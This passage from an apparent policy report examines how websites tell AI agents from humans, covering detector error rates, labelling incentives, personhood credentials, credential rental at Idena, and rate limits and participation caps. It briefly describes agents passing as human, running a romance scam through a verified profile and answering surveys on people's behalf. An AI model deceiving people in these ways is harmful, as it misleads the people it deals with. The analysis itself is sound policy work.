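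Even an accurate test can wrongly flag many humans when most accounts are human. Suppose a website has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5 per cent belong to agents. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the humans. It flags 47,500 of the 50,000 agents and 9,500 of the 950,000 humans. Of the 57,000 flagged accounts, one in six is human.

In general, if *b* is the share of accounts that belong to agents, *d* the share of agents that the detector catches and *f* the share of humans it wrongly flags, the human share of flagged accounts is

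*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*].

The table shows how the result changes when agents are rarer, more common or better at hiding. The detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of humans in every row.

| Agents among 1,000,000 accounts | Share of agents caught | Agents flagged | Agents missed | Humans flagged | Human share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
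| 1% | 95% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 20% | 95% | 190,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| 5% | 50% | 25,000 | 25,000 | 9,500 | 28% |

A website usually doesn't know what share of its accounts belong to AI agents. Hadfield and colleagues cite a Cloudflare report from July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700 per cent. But these figures are counts of requests, and one agent can send thousands while a person reads a single page, so they don't measure agents' share of accounts.

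In survey tests by Zhang and colleagues, 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific failed, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. If people on Prolific fail at the in-person rate and every agent fails, then only about 3.7 per cent of the Prolific respondents are agents, and nearly 40 per cent of those who failed are human.

A second test can help only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the original example, an independent test with the same error rates would reduce the number of wrongly flagged humans from 9,500 to 95, while still catching about 45,000 agents. But someone who fails one behavioural test because they use a screen reader may well fail the next for the same reason.

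These errors matter less when a flag has mild consequences. If the website only shows flagged users an extra page, 9,500 people lose a few seconds each. If it removes flagged accounts from a vote, 9,500 people cannot vote, while the 2,500 agents it missed still can.

### The incentive to hide

Owners have little reason to label their agents if the label leads to worse treatment. Suppose an account is worth $100 a month to an agent's owner if the agent passes as human, but only $60 if the owner labels it, because the website restricts labelled agents. If the website catches a hidden agent, it closes the account and the owner gets nothing. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, hiding the agent is worth 100(1 − *p*) dollars on average, so labelling is better only if *p* is above 40 per cent.

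More generally, write *L* for the value of a labelled account, *U* for the value of an unlabelled one, and *F* for any fine on top of losing the account. An owner who cares only about money will label the agent if

*L* > (1 − *p*)*U* − *pF*.

If the website catches 95 per cent of hidden agents, hiding is worth only $5 and nearly every owner should choose the label. But Zhang and colleagues found that custom-built agents can be much harder to catch than simple commercial ones. An owner whose agent has only a 20 per cent chance of being caught can expect $80 from hiding it. The restrictions then fall on weak agents and on owners who are honest anyway, although the website probably wanted to restrict the strong agents.

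Labels can disadvantage the people behind an agent even when a website treats labelled agents and people alike. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who uses an AI agent risks legal liability for what it does, so even well-meaning owners would rather their agents were untraceable. Chan and colleagues also warn that advertisers, governments and attackers could use a long-lasting ID to follow an agent and learn about its user. Customers may also prefer to deal with people, and Stanford HAI suggested that "fully human" service might become a mark of luxury.

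One remedy is to reward labelling. Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which are separate interfaces with simpler pages and higher rate limits than people get. If these advantages make a labelled account worth $120, an agent's owner has a reason to label it even if the website can't detect agents. Some ordinary software would probably claim to be an agent to get the same benefits, but Chan and colleagues don't see this as a serious problem, because the rules for agents would then apply to that software too.

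Benefits can also attract untrustworthy participants. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, and other research found that the company often hadn't checked them. A website that rewards agents for carrying labels, without checking that the labels are accurate, could likewise attract untrustworthy agents.

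This remedy is harder to use with a levelling rule, which is meant to reduce agents' advantage, because higher limits may increase that advantage. The benefit therefore has to be one that doesn't help an agent win. For example, a grant programme could let labelled agents submit applications directly through its software instead of filling in web forms, while still allowing each principal only one application.

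The other remedy is to restrict unlabelled accounts. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of requests without an ID, and requiring an ID for large payments or for contacting people. They compare this with HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, which became standard without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about websites that didn't use it. However, someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no AI company to issue an ID. Unless they can easily get an ID elsewhere, they would have to switch to a large company's agent or lose access, which is the kind of barrier to newcomers that strict neutrality is meant to prevent. The effect on newcomers therefore depends largely on who decides which IDs a website recognises.

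A rate limit set at a human pace barely affects people, and it gives anyone whose agent needs to work faster a reason to label the agent. Such a limit works well for downloading pages or searching for flights. But casting a vote takes only one request, so the limit doesn't hinder an unlabelled agent, and one person with 1,000 accounts run by such agents can still vote 1,000 times. To prevent this, the website would have to restrict every account that is neither labelled as an agent nor shown to be human, and its human users would need a way to prove they are human, such as a personhood credential.

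## Proving that a participant is human

A website can avoid having to detect AI agents by certifying people and putting every other account in a default class with tighter limits. An agent stays in that class even if it imitates human behaviour perfectly.

This approach disadvantages people who don't have a certificate. In the earlier example of a website with 950,000 human accounts, the detector wrongly flagged 9,500 people. If 5 per cent of the people on that website can't or won't get a certificate, the website will treat 47,500 people like unlabelled agents. Agent owners also gain a reason to get hold of other people's certificates.

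### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is one real person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a general design that relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Some of them work at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, the largest system of this kind. They disclose the connection and say they endorse no particular system.

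Their design has two main requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can use the credential to link her activity on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records. In a typical version, it works like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that she is real and hasn't enrolled before. If it relies on tax numbers, it can mark her number as used without recording which credential she received.
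2. Her phone creates a secret number, which it keeps, and a matching public value, which goes on the issuer's list of valid credentials.
3. When she signs up to a website, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret behind some entry on the list. The website doesn't learn which entry.
4. Her phone also computes a pseudonym that she will always have on that website and nowhere else.
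5. After a set period, the credential expires or the issuer checks that the original holder still has it.

Buterin (2025), in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, gives a simple formula for the pseudonym. It uses a hash function *H*, which always turns the same input into the same output but is practically impossible to run backwards. If her secret is *s*, the public entry is *H*(*s*), and her pseudonym on website *a* is

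*H*(*s*, *a*).

The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the pseudonym and one of the public entries come from the same *s*.

If she tries to open a second account on a forum, the formula produces the same pseudonym and the forum can refuse. On a shop's website, *a* is different, so she gets an unrelated pseudonym, and the forum and the shop can't link her accounts by comparing databases. A website can also allow, say, three accounts per credential, or ban a pseudonym so that its owner can't return under a new name. World ID can also give a person separate pseudonyms for different actions within the same app.

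The cryptography hides only the credential. Adler and colleagues point out that websites can still recognise visitors by other means, such as their browser settings. The formal theory is also new. Millions of people had already enrolled in World ID when Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, described their work as initiating the study of a rigorous cryptographic foundation for these proofs.

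Each issuer limits a person to one credential, but someone who enrols with three issuers can open three accounts on a website that accepts all three. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part, and because three fake accounts do much less damage than a hundred. That is reasonable for a discussion forum, but in a close vote, people with three credentials would have three times the say of people with one.

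### Documents, biometrics and vouching

An issuer needs a way to tell whether an applicant has already enrolled. The main options are government documents, biometrics and vouching by other people.

Government documents are the easiest basis for proving that someone is human. Many passports contain a chip with information signed by the issuing state, which a phone can read and software can turn into a zero-knowledge proof. But Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification. Stateless people may be unable to get a credential, and people with two citizenships can get two. A website that relied on passports would also have to trust every government whose passports it accepted. A false passport is expensive for an ordinary fraudster, but Buterin warns that a hostile intelligence agency could print millions of fake identities.

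Biometric systems measure a part of the body and compare the result with the records of everyone already enrolled. World ID, formerly Worldcoin, photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb. Nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint, so these systems could cover almost everyone. However, people with certain injuries can't enrol, and everyone else has to get to a device.

The number of comparisons makes accuracy harder as a biometric system grows. Suppose the chance that two different people's irises match by mistake is *f*, and *N* people have already enrolled. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the system wrongly rejects a new applicant as a duplicate is

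1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is roughly *fN* when *fN* is small.

With a false match rate of one in a billion and 10 million people enrolled, the system would turn away about 1 per cent of honest applicants. If enrolment grew tenfold, the false match rate would have to fall to a tenth of its level to keep that share constant. Requiring a closer resemblance before declaring a match lets these applicants in, but it also lets more people enrol twice.

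Privacy is another concern, because nobody can replace a leaked iris. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that World ID stores a code computed from the iris instead of the image, unless the person chooses otherwise. It also cites a white paper in which the company behind World ID says it expects determined attackers to spoof or compromise the Orb. The company has published the Orb's schematics, but these don't show a user whether the Orb in front of them follows the published design.

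In vouching systems, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person. The first members usually need some other proof, such as a document or a meeting in person. Certificates from a trusted authority leave open the question of who verifies the authority, and *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, by Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, reviews vouching systems as a response to that question. Vouching can work for stateless people, who have no papers, because their neighbours can vouch for them.

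Vouching is weaker at showing that someone is enrolling for the first time. A person's colleagues and her football team can each honestly vouch for her without knowing about each other, and she ends up with two credentials. Issuers can look for suspicious patterns in who vouches for whom, but this requires them to know a lot about people's relationships. Buterin names Circles as one of the largest working examples and says the biggest problem for such projects is growing to a very large number of users.

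| Source of uniqueness | Coverage | Main errors | Privacy risk | Cost of a false identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Excludes about 850 million people without official ID | Extra credentials for people with several citizenships | Issuer sees legal identity at enrolment | High for individuals, low for a dishonest state |
| Biometrics | Nearly universal where devices are available | Wrong matches, and injuries that prevent a scan | A leaked iris or fingerprint is permanent | High unless somebody learns to fool the device |
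| Vouching | Depends on knowing existing members | One person enrols through separate social circles | Issuer may learn who knows whom | Low for anyone with cooperative friends |

The Ethereum Foundation describes a similar trade-off between strong signals, such as passports, and weak ones, such as email addresses. Strong signals are expensive for websites because accepting them brings regulatory obligations, while weak ones are cheap to get and easy to forge in bulk. One response is to combine weak signals, as Human Passport (formerly Gitcoin Passport) does by adding them up into a score that some grant programmes use to screen out fake applicants.

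### Enrolment and regulation

World ID is much larger than its competitors but covers a tiny part of the world's population. Adler and colleagues cite an announcement of 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, compared with about 17,000 members of the vouching system Proof of Humanity in 2022. In June 2025, Buterin wrote that World ID had recently passed 10 million users. DL News, covering his essay, reported more than 26 million. The two figures may cover different groups, such as people who have had a scan and people who have only installed the app.

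Even 26 million people is about 0.3 per cent of humanity, so a global website that accepted only World ID would put almost all its human users in the default class. A credential works better for a smaller mechanism whose participants mostly have the same document, such as a city consultation that accepts the national identity card.

Enrolment also depends on regulators. Several governments had restricted World ID's data collection by mid-2024, and some later lifted the restrictions. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred the company behind World ID from paying people for iris scans, because payment could undermine free consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there. If a website relies on one issuer, a decision like this can cut off new users in a whole country.

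The Brazilian decision concerned privacy, but it also bears on the quality of the credentials. People who enrol for a payment may not care what happens to the credential afterwards and may be willing to let somebody else use it.

### Renting out a verified account

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, is the best-documented case. It was designed to give each person one account, one vote and one reward, without documents or biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. Each puzzle showed a set of photos in two different orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Because everyone took the test at once, a person could pass for only one account, or perhaps two or three if unusually quick.

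According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, no bots passed the tests to create fake accounts between the launch and May 2022. This period predates today's AI models, but the result makes the case useful because whatever went wrong was not caused by a failure to tell people from machines.

Idena also discouraged the sale of accounts by locking 20 per cent of each account's rewards. Withdrawing them destroyed the account's verified status. Suppose an account holds $50 in locked rewards and its owner sells the secret key for $60. She still knows the key, so she can withdraw the $50 straight after the sale and leave the buyer with a worthless account. Buyers don't buy because they know this. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that the protocol undermined account trading during this period.

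People rented out their accounts instead. Operators, whom the researchers call puppeteers, paid participants to keep passing the tests and controlled the accounts in between. Participants had a reason to keep cooperating because the payments would otherwise stop. The rewards were small, between $2 and $14 for about half an hour's work every one to three weeks.

By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6 per cent of the distinct entities in the network, controlled at least 40 per cent of the accounts and the distribution of about 48 per cent of the rewards. The three largest controlled about 19 per cent of the accounts. If every account had one vote and those 23 entities voted the same way, they would win any majority vote in which fewer than two-thirds of the other accounts took part.

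Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that Idena had achieved Sybil resistance in theory, since nearly every account corresponded to a different human, but not in practice. They argue that filtering out people who act like bots is the same problem as preventing collusion, which no test of whether a participant is human can solve. Coauthors Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. However, some of the pools were genuinely cooperative, and outsiders couldn't always tell them from the others.

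Idena paid people just for being verified, which most websites don't do. But a credential can still be valuable on a site that doesn't pay for verification, for example if it lets someone enter a grant round or buy concert tickets. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" if a service doesn't limit how often people can use a credential. In these farms, people would verify accounts and hand them over to AI systems, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each.

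One argument for strictly limiting credentials per person is that the limit makes them scarce and therefore expensive to buy, since a person who sells her only credential loses access to everything it opens. This is a good argument about sales, but it is weaker for rentals. A person who has never heard of a grant round loses nothing by letting somebody else enter it with her credential, and she can still use the credential everywhere else. The separate pseudonyms that protect her privacy also prevent other websites from detecting the rental.

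Regular checks stop a buyer from keeping an account whose original owner has disappeared, but they don't prevent renting, because a renter can pay the owner to turn up. Idena checked its members every few weeks, and the puppeteers paid account owners to attend as part of their business.

### Coercion, exclusion and lost phones

Rental is at least voluntary, but somebody with enough power over a person can demand her secret *s*, compute *H*(*s*, *a*) for every website *a*, and find all her accounts. Buterin notes that the United States has started requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that an employer could easily impose a similar condition.

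He mentions a partial defence in which the user and the website compute the pseudonym together. The user then can't prove which account is hers without the website's help, so handing over her secret reveals less. But the website has to be available for the calculation, and a government can pressure it too.

Other people never get a credential. Refugees may have lost their documents, and Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could stop dissidents from enrolling. They also point out that paperwork discourages people from claiming benefits they are entitled to, so a credential meant to keep bots out of an aid programme could keep out some of the people the programme is meant to help. The harm is smaller if the credential is required only for optional features and not for the basic service.

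If an issuer protects privacy by keeping no record of who received which credential, it can't tell which one to cancel when someone loses a phone. It can give people backup codes in advance, or let credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts 30 days, a person who loses it at a random moment waits 15 days on average for a new one, and a thief can use the old one during that time. That may be tolerable for a discussion forum, but a voter who loses her phone the week before a referendum might be unable to vote.

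Replacing lost credentials too readily also weakens the limit. In the simple version of the formula, a new phone has a new secret, so its owner gets new pseudonyms everywhere. Someone banned from a forum could report her phone lost and rejoin under a new pseudonym. To prevent this, the issuer has to carry something over from the old credential, which usually means storing more information about her.

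### Buterin's case against one identity per person

Some of these problems come from poor security or missing documents, and better technology might reduce them. Buterin argues that the most serious ones come from the rule of one identity per person and would remain even if the cryptography worked perfectly. In a 2023 essay on biometric proof of personhood, he concluded that no existing method was ideal. In his 2025 essay, he also questions whether strict uniqueness is the right goal.

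His main concern is pseudonymity. Today an ordinary person can fairly easily open about five Google accounts, so she can discuss her health or her politics under a name nobody connects with her job. With a one-per-person credential, he expects most social media companies to allow each user a single permanent account. The company still wouldn't know her legal name, but everything she did there would be under one identity, so one slip would expose all of it. Pseudonyms are already fragile, because it takes only 33 bits of information to pick out one person from the world's population (2³³ is about 8.6 billion), and AI tools are good at matching people's writing style and posting times.

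Buterin wants no fixed number of identities per person that outsiders can know. If everyone were allowed exactly five, an official who knew the limit could still coerce people by demanding all five.

Buterin also rejects the opposite approach of charging a flat price for each account. Suppose *A* has ten times the resources of *B* and can buy ten times as many votes. *A* also has about ten times as much at stake, so each vote is worth ten times as much to *A*. Voting is therefore worth about 100 times as much to *A*, who will put far more effort into winning. He argues that if *N* identities are worth *N*² to their owner, they should also cost *N*².

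This pricing follows quadratic voting, with the total cost rising as the square of the number of identities. If the first identity costs $1, adding a second account for private conversations costs only $3 more. Getting a thousand identities to swing a vote costs $1 million, compared with $1,000 at a flat price.

Nobody can charge these prices directly without knowing who is buying. If a seller can't tell that ten purchases came from one person, each looks like a first purchase and costs $1. But a seller who can match purchases to people has the list of linked identities that Buterin wants to avoid.

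As a practical solution, Buterin therefore proposes what he calls pluralistic identity, in which no single issuer dominates. It can be based on vouching, or it can mean that websites accept many kinds of ID, as most do now. A person might already have a passport and a Google account, and could get a third kind of ID with some effort and a fourth with more. Each additional identity is harder to get than the last, even though no one counts how many a person has. People whom one system excludes can also use another. His greatest worry about World ID and similar projects is that one of them might become so common that websites would stop accepting anything else.

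Buterin doesn't measure this cost curve, and his description covers only what one person can obtain in her own name. An operator who rents credentials pays each owner separately, so a thousand credentials cost roughly a thousand times as much as one. At Idena, the cost per account may have fallen as operations grew, since Ohlhaver and colleagues found economies of scale. Pluralistic identity thus does more to protect honest people's privacy than to stop a well-funded operator.

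### A human behind the account, an agent at the keyboard

A working credential shows that an account belongs to a human, but not that a human is operating it. Adler and colleagues give the example of somebody who verifies a dating profile and then lets an AI agent run a romance scam through it. The credential limits the scammer to one profile, which makes the scam less profitable, but the person at the other end can't tell from it whether a human or an AI is writing the messages.

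A website that wants to forbid this has to watch what accounts do after they sign up. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours of the day. This is behavioural detection again, with the same errors, but the website can now stop a banned person from opening another account.

Whether the limit matters depends on what the mechanism needs from people. A referendum needs each person to have one vote, and it can still work if some people ask an agent to submit theirs. An opinion survey needs each person's own answers. If Westwood's survey agent had to use a different credential for each response, someone trying to change a poll would need the cooperation of up to 52 people instead of inventing them. But a panel member could still earn the fee by letting an agent answer for her, and the response would carry a valid credential.

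Credentials also don't remove differences in capability between agents. A grant programme that accepts one application per credential can stop a principal from submitting fifty, but that principal's single application may still come from a much better agent than other applicants use.

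## Rate limits and participation caps

A participation cap limits how much one participant may enter, hold or win. A strict example is a limit of one application per person. A rate limit is a cap per unit of time, such as 100 page requests an hour. Most caps are behaviour-based rules, because the operator only counts what each participant does.

### What a cap counts

Operators usually limit requests, entries, holdings or winnings, and the right choice depends on what is in short supply. A limit on requests protects servers, and a limit on entries protects reviewers' time, but neither stops one strong applicant from winning most of the money with a few excellent applications. Preventing that requires a cap on holdings or winnings, which can also stop participants from doing what the mechanism is meant for. If a prediction market lets each trader hold at most 100 contracts that pay $1 each,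 someone who knows the price is badly wrong can stake no more than $100, and the price may stay wrong.

The operator must also decide what the limit applies to. A limit per account is the easiest to run but also the easiest to evade. A limit per person needs evidence such as a personhood credential. A limit per payment, such as one allowance for each subscription, means each extra allowance costs money. If the allowance grows in proportion to a deposit, nobody gains by splitting one deposit across several accounts, but richer participants get higher limits.

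### How software enforces a limit

Many websites use a method called a token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to *B* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per second. A request uses one token, and the website refuses or delays requests when the bucket is empty. Over *t* seconds, an account can therefore make at most

*B* + *rt* requests.

Suppose a rate limit gives each account 20 tokens, takes one for each request, and adds one every five seconds up to a maximum of 20. A person can open a dozen pages in quick succession without noticing the limit, while an agent that never stops can make 740 requests in the first hour. If its owner has ten accounts, the agent can make 7,400.

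The token bucket needs a server that recognises each account. An anonymous peer-to-peer network has no such server, so its members can't easily tell whether a thousand messages came from a thousand people or from one. The rate-limiting nullifier (RLN) is a cryptographic method for this situation. It keeps members anonymous while they stay within the limit and reveals the secret key of anyone who exceeds it. In the simplest version, which allows one message per period, it works like this:

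1. A member joins by depositing a stake and adding a public value, computed from her secret key, to a shared list.
2. In each period, her key and the period's number together determine the slope of a secret line.
3. When she sends a message, her software converts it into a number *x* and publishes the point on her line at *x*. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the point is on the line of somebody on the list, without showing whose.
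4. She also publishes a tag, called a nullifier, which is the same for all her messages in that period and changes in the next.
5. If two messages have the same tag, anyone can draw the line through their two points and work out her key. Whoever has her key can remove her from the list and take her stake.

The specification from Vac, a research group that works on peer-to-peer messaging, gives the formula. If *k* is the key and *H* is a hash function, the line for period *t* is

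*y* = *k* + *ax*, where *a* = *H*(*k*, *t*).

Suppose the key is 7 and the slope in this period is 3. The first message gives *x* = 2, so the member publishes the point (2, 13). This doesn't reveal her key, because infinitely many lines pass through one point. If she sends a second message with *x* = 5, she also publishes (5, 22). The slope must be (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, so the key is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Real systems use enormous numbers, but the calculation is the same. If she had waited until the next period, the second point would have been on a line with a different slope, and nobody could have used the two points to find her key.

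Members need the tag to tell which points belong together. The original proposal, *Semaphore RLN, rate limiting nullifier*, suggested a similar tag after noting that sharing every message with every member would take a lot of resources. PSE, a privacy research group at the Ethereum Foundation, explains in *Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN)* why a limit of one message per period is too strict for most uses. A version with a higher limit numbers the messages in each period and gives each number its own line. The sender proves that her number is within the limit, and using the same number twice puts two points on one line.

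Vac's *Rate Limiting Nullifier (RLN)* describes a use of RLN on Status Network, a blockchain that gives each user a fixed number of free transactions per period instead of charging fees. Fees normally limit spam on blockchains, so a free service needs another way to limit it.

Anonymous rate-limited credentials (ARC) do a similar job for ordinary websites. An issuer gives each user one credential with a secret *s*. For each request to website *a* in a given period, the user's software picks an unused number *i* between 1 and the limit and sends a tag. In simplified form, leaving out the period, the tag is

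*H*(*s*, *a*, *i*).

A zero-knowledge proof shows that *i* is within the limit without revealing *i*. If the limit is three, a fourth request has to reuse a number, so its tag matches an earlier one and the website refuses it. The first three tags look unrelated, so the website can't tell that they came from the same user. Unlike RLN, ARC doesn't expose or fine anyone who tries to exceed the limit, because the website can turn the request away.

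Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposed this approach for AI agents, and IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft, sets out a version based on ARC. The draft describes a service with many subscribers, only a few of whom visit a particular website. A limit on each agent will restrain those few when a limit on the whole service won't. This would partly solve the problem of the 1,000 signed votes from chatgpt.com, since the website could allow each credential one vote, though it would still have to trust the company to give each customer only one credential.

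The privacy of these credentials also protects abusers. According to the draft, the method can't support lists of allowed or banned agents, or audits of what a particular bot has done. A website can slow down an abusive agent but can't recognise it if it returns the next day.

Since 2022, Apple has run a related system that gives users a limited, regularly renewed batch of one-time tokens, which they can use on websites without their visits being linked. A limit works only if it is tied to something scarce, which in Apple's system is an approved device. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, thinks the system has shown that rate limits are an effective tool for websites. But it objects that the tokens depend on the device maker controlling the user's device, so a website that requires them also requires people to accept Apple's rules about software.

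### Limits on orders, applications and entries

US exchanges for options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price) attract ordinary customers by letting their orders trade ahead of professionals' orders at the same price and by charging them low fees or none. Originally anyone who wasn't a registered broker or dealer got these advantages, including hedge funds that traded by algorithm. Since 2009 the exchanges have used a threshold based on behaviour, and a customer who places more than 390 orders a day on average during a month loses the advantages.

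The International Securities Exchange (ISE) set its threshold at 390 orders a day because that equals one order for every minute of the trading day. *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2009), issued by the SEC, the US markets regulator, reports the data behind the rule. At one large retail broker, 5,922 accounts placed options orders on a typical day; 3,765 placed exactly one, and only 17 placed more than ten. The busiest account over a whole week placed 27 orders, compared with 1,950 for a trader at the threshold.

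Several traders complained that the rule discriminated against them, and one argued that it would force retail customers to give up trading technology. The SEC replied that the law prohibits only unfair discrimination and that customers could use any technology they liked. A customer with an advanced algorithm who places 100 orders a day keeps the advantages, as did one of the objectors, who placed about 170.

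Algorithms made it hard to say what counts as one order toward the threshold. Markets Media reported that loose interpretations had let some professional traders keep benefits meant for ordinary customers. In 2016 the SEC approved more detailed counting rules (Federal Register, 2016) for the Chicago Board Options Exchange (Cboe). A customer's large order counts once even if a broker's algorithm splits it into fifty smaller purchases of the same option. If the algorithm places orders on both sides of the market or in several options, each one counts. Cancelling and replacing an order usually counts as a new order. A combined order counts once if it has up to eight parts, but once per part if it has nine or more.

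The rule is still in force, and the exchanges tightened its timing in 2026. Under the old schedule, a customer who exceeded the threshold in January might keep the advantages until April. According to Cboe's *Amendment to Professional Designation* (2026), brokers have had to review customers monthly since 1 July, so the same customer would lose the advantages in February. The exchange operator MIAX made the same change. Its filing, published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), repeats the original aim of "leveling the playing field" for retail investors but doesn't estimate how much they have gained.

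The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund biomedical research, limit entries instead. Since the 25 September 2025 deadline, they have accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. The terms of the cap don't mention AI, but NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) explains that some investigators were submitting unusually large numbers of applications, possibly written with AI tools, which could be unfair and strain the review process. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* adds that the year an application counts toward depends on when an advisory council is due to consider it, and that training and conference grants are exempt.

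Under the same policy, NIH refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. This is much harder to check than the cap, which NIH can enforce just by counting applications. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires the university's investigators to certify that their applications comply.

The cap hasn't stopped the total number of applications from growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 round, before the small-business deadlines, compared with a record 33,640 for May 2026. Most review meetings will discuss only 30 to 35 per cent of applications, instead of about half. Volume might have risen more without the cap, so these figures don't measure its effect.

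The cap will probably have a small effect, though, because only 1.3 per cent of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six applications. That is 13 in every 1,000. If each of those 13 would have sent ten, a cap of six removes 52 applications. If AI tools lead just one in ten of the other applicants to send one more, that adds about 99. A cap can stop a few people from flooding a mechanism, but it doesn't help much when many people each submit slightly more.

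NIH have also proposed capping the number of research project grants an investigator can hold at once, with the cap set between two and four. R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others* reports that 10.7 per cent of investigators held three or more in 2025. NIH estimate that a cap of two would let them fund 5,230 more investigators, and a cap of four 1,900 more. Donna Ginther, who coauthored one of the papers that NIH cite, points out that a hard cap could block a leading Alzheimer's researcher with an excellent new idea. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026), published after the consultation, still describes the cap as proposed.

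Daily fantasy sports had a similar problem before language models. Players pay to enter a line-up of real athletes, and the line-ups that score best in that day's games win prizes. Skilled players used software to enter hundreds of different line-ups in one contest. Miller and Singer, writing for the consultancy McKinsey in 2015, reported that 1.3 per cent of players won 91 per cent of player profits in the first half of that year's baseball season.

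In 2016 Massachusetts introduced entry limits that depend on the size of the contest. A player could submit one entry in a contest of up to 12 entries, and at most 150 entries or 3 per cent of the total, whichever was lower, in a contest of more than 100. The largest operators also adopted 150 as their usual maximum, which is 0.15 per cent of the entries in a contest of 100,000. The limit doesn't make anyone's line-ups worse, so a player with better forecasts still earns more from each entry. Later profit figures that would show whether the limits made winnings more equal are hard to find.

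### Slowing BitTorrent or slowing heavy users

Comcast, a US internet provider, replaced a class-based limit with a behaviour-based one. In 2007 it was disrupting BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that used a lot of capacity, by sending each computer a forged message, apparently from the other, that closed the connection. Associated Press reporters found that this could block even a copy of the King James Bible. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Comcast to stop in August 2008. A court overturned the order in 2010 because the commission lacked the authority to make it, but by then Comcast had switched to a limit that did not depend on which application people were using.

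Bastian, Klieber and colleagues describe the new system in *Comcast's Protocol-Agnostic Congestion Management System* (2010). The system first checked whether a neighbourhood's connection was nearly full. If so, it looked for customers who, over about 15 minutes, had used more than 70 per cent of the speed they paid for, and gave their traffic lower priority until their use fell below 50 per cent. In a trial in Colorado Springs in August 2008, this affected an average of 22 out of 6,016 subscribers a day. Comcast said in 2018 that it had switched the system off because network improvements had made it unnecessary.

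The old rule used BitTorrent as a proxy for heavy use, so it also applied to people sharing a small file. The new rule measured the use that caused the congestion, and it slowed people only while their neighbours needed the capacity. A person backing up family videos could still trigger it as easily as someone sharing films on BitTorrent.

Some AI companies are again distinguishing between kinds of use. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that Anthropic lets subscribers use Claude through other companies' agent tools, but charges this use to a separate monthly credit. Axios explains the economics by comparing a person, who might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, with a coding agent, which can make thousands of requests. Some subscribers reacted angrily, and OpenAI took the opposite approach by offering new business customers two free months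 of Codex, its coding agent.

Anthropic could instead have given each subscriber one allowance of computing power to use however they liked. With separate meters for its own app and outside tools, someone who sends ten prompts through an outside tool uses the special credit, while someone who sends two hundred through the app doesn't. Separate meters may be easier for the company to budget for, but they also give outside tools a reason to pose as the official app.

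### When splitting pays

A participant who has reached a cap can often continue under another identity. Suppose each identity may submit *c* entries, each entry is worth *v* after the cost of producing it, and another identity costs *k*. The extra identity brings in *cv*, so the cap holds only if

*k* > *cv*.

With ten entries worth $3 each, another identity is worth $30. If a participant can rent a personhood credential for $20, she gains $10 and the cap fails. With a hundred rented credentials she gains $1,000, unless the additional entries compete with one another and reduce *v*. The table compares this case (first row) with four others.

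| Entries per identity | Value of each entry | Cost of another identity | Gain from splitting | Does the cap hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3 | $20 | $10 | No |
| 6 | $3 | $20 | −$2 | Yes |
| 10 | $3 | $40 | −$10 | Yes |
| 10 | $1 | $20 | −$10 | Yes |
| 100 | $1 | $40 | $60 | No |

A generous cap spares heavy human users but makes each extra identity more valuable to an evader. For example, a customer who stays just below the generous options threshold can place about 8,000 orders in a month of 21 trading days. If trading ahead of professionals is worth 10 cents an order, another identity is worth about $800 a month.

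The exchanges respond by counting people instead of accounts. JD Supra reports that customers have to add up the orders from all the accounts they own, so opening a second one doesn't help them stay under the threshold. Brokers can enforce this because they have to verify their customers' identities. But when the SEC approved the ISE's rule, it noted that brokers had to check only their own records. Someone who placed 350 orders a day through each of two brokers would exceed the threshold without either broker seeing it.

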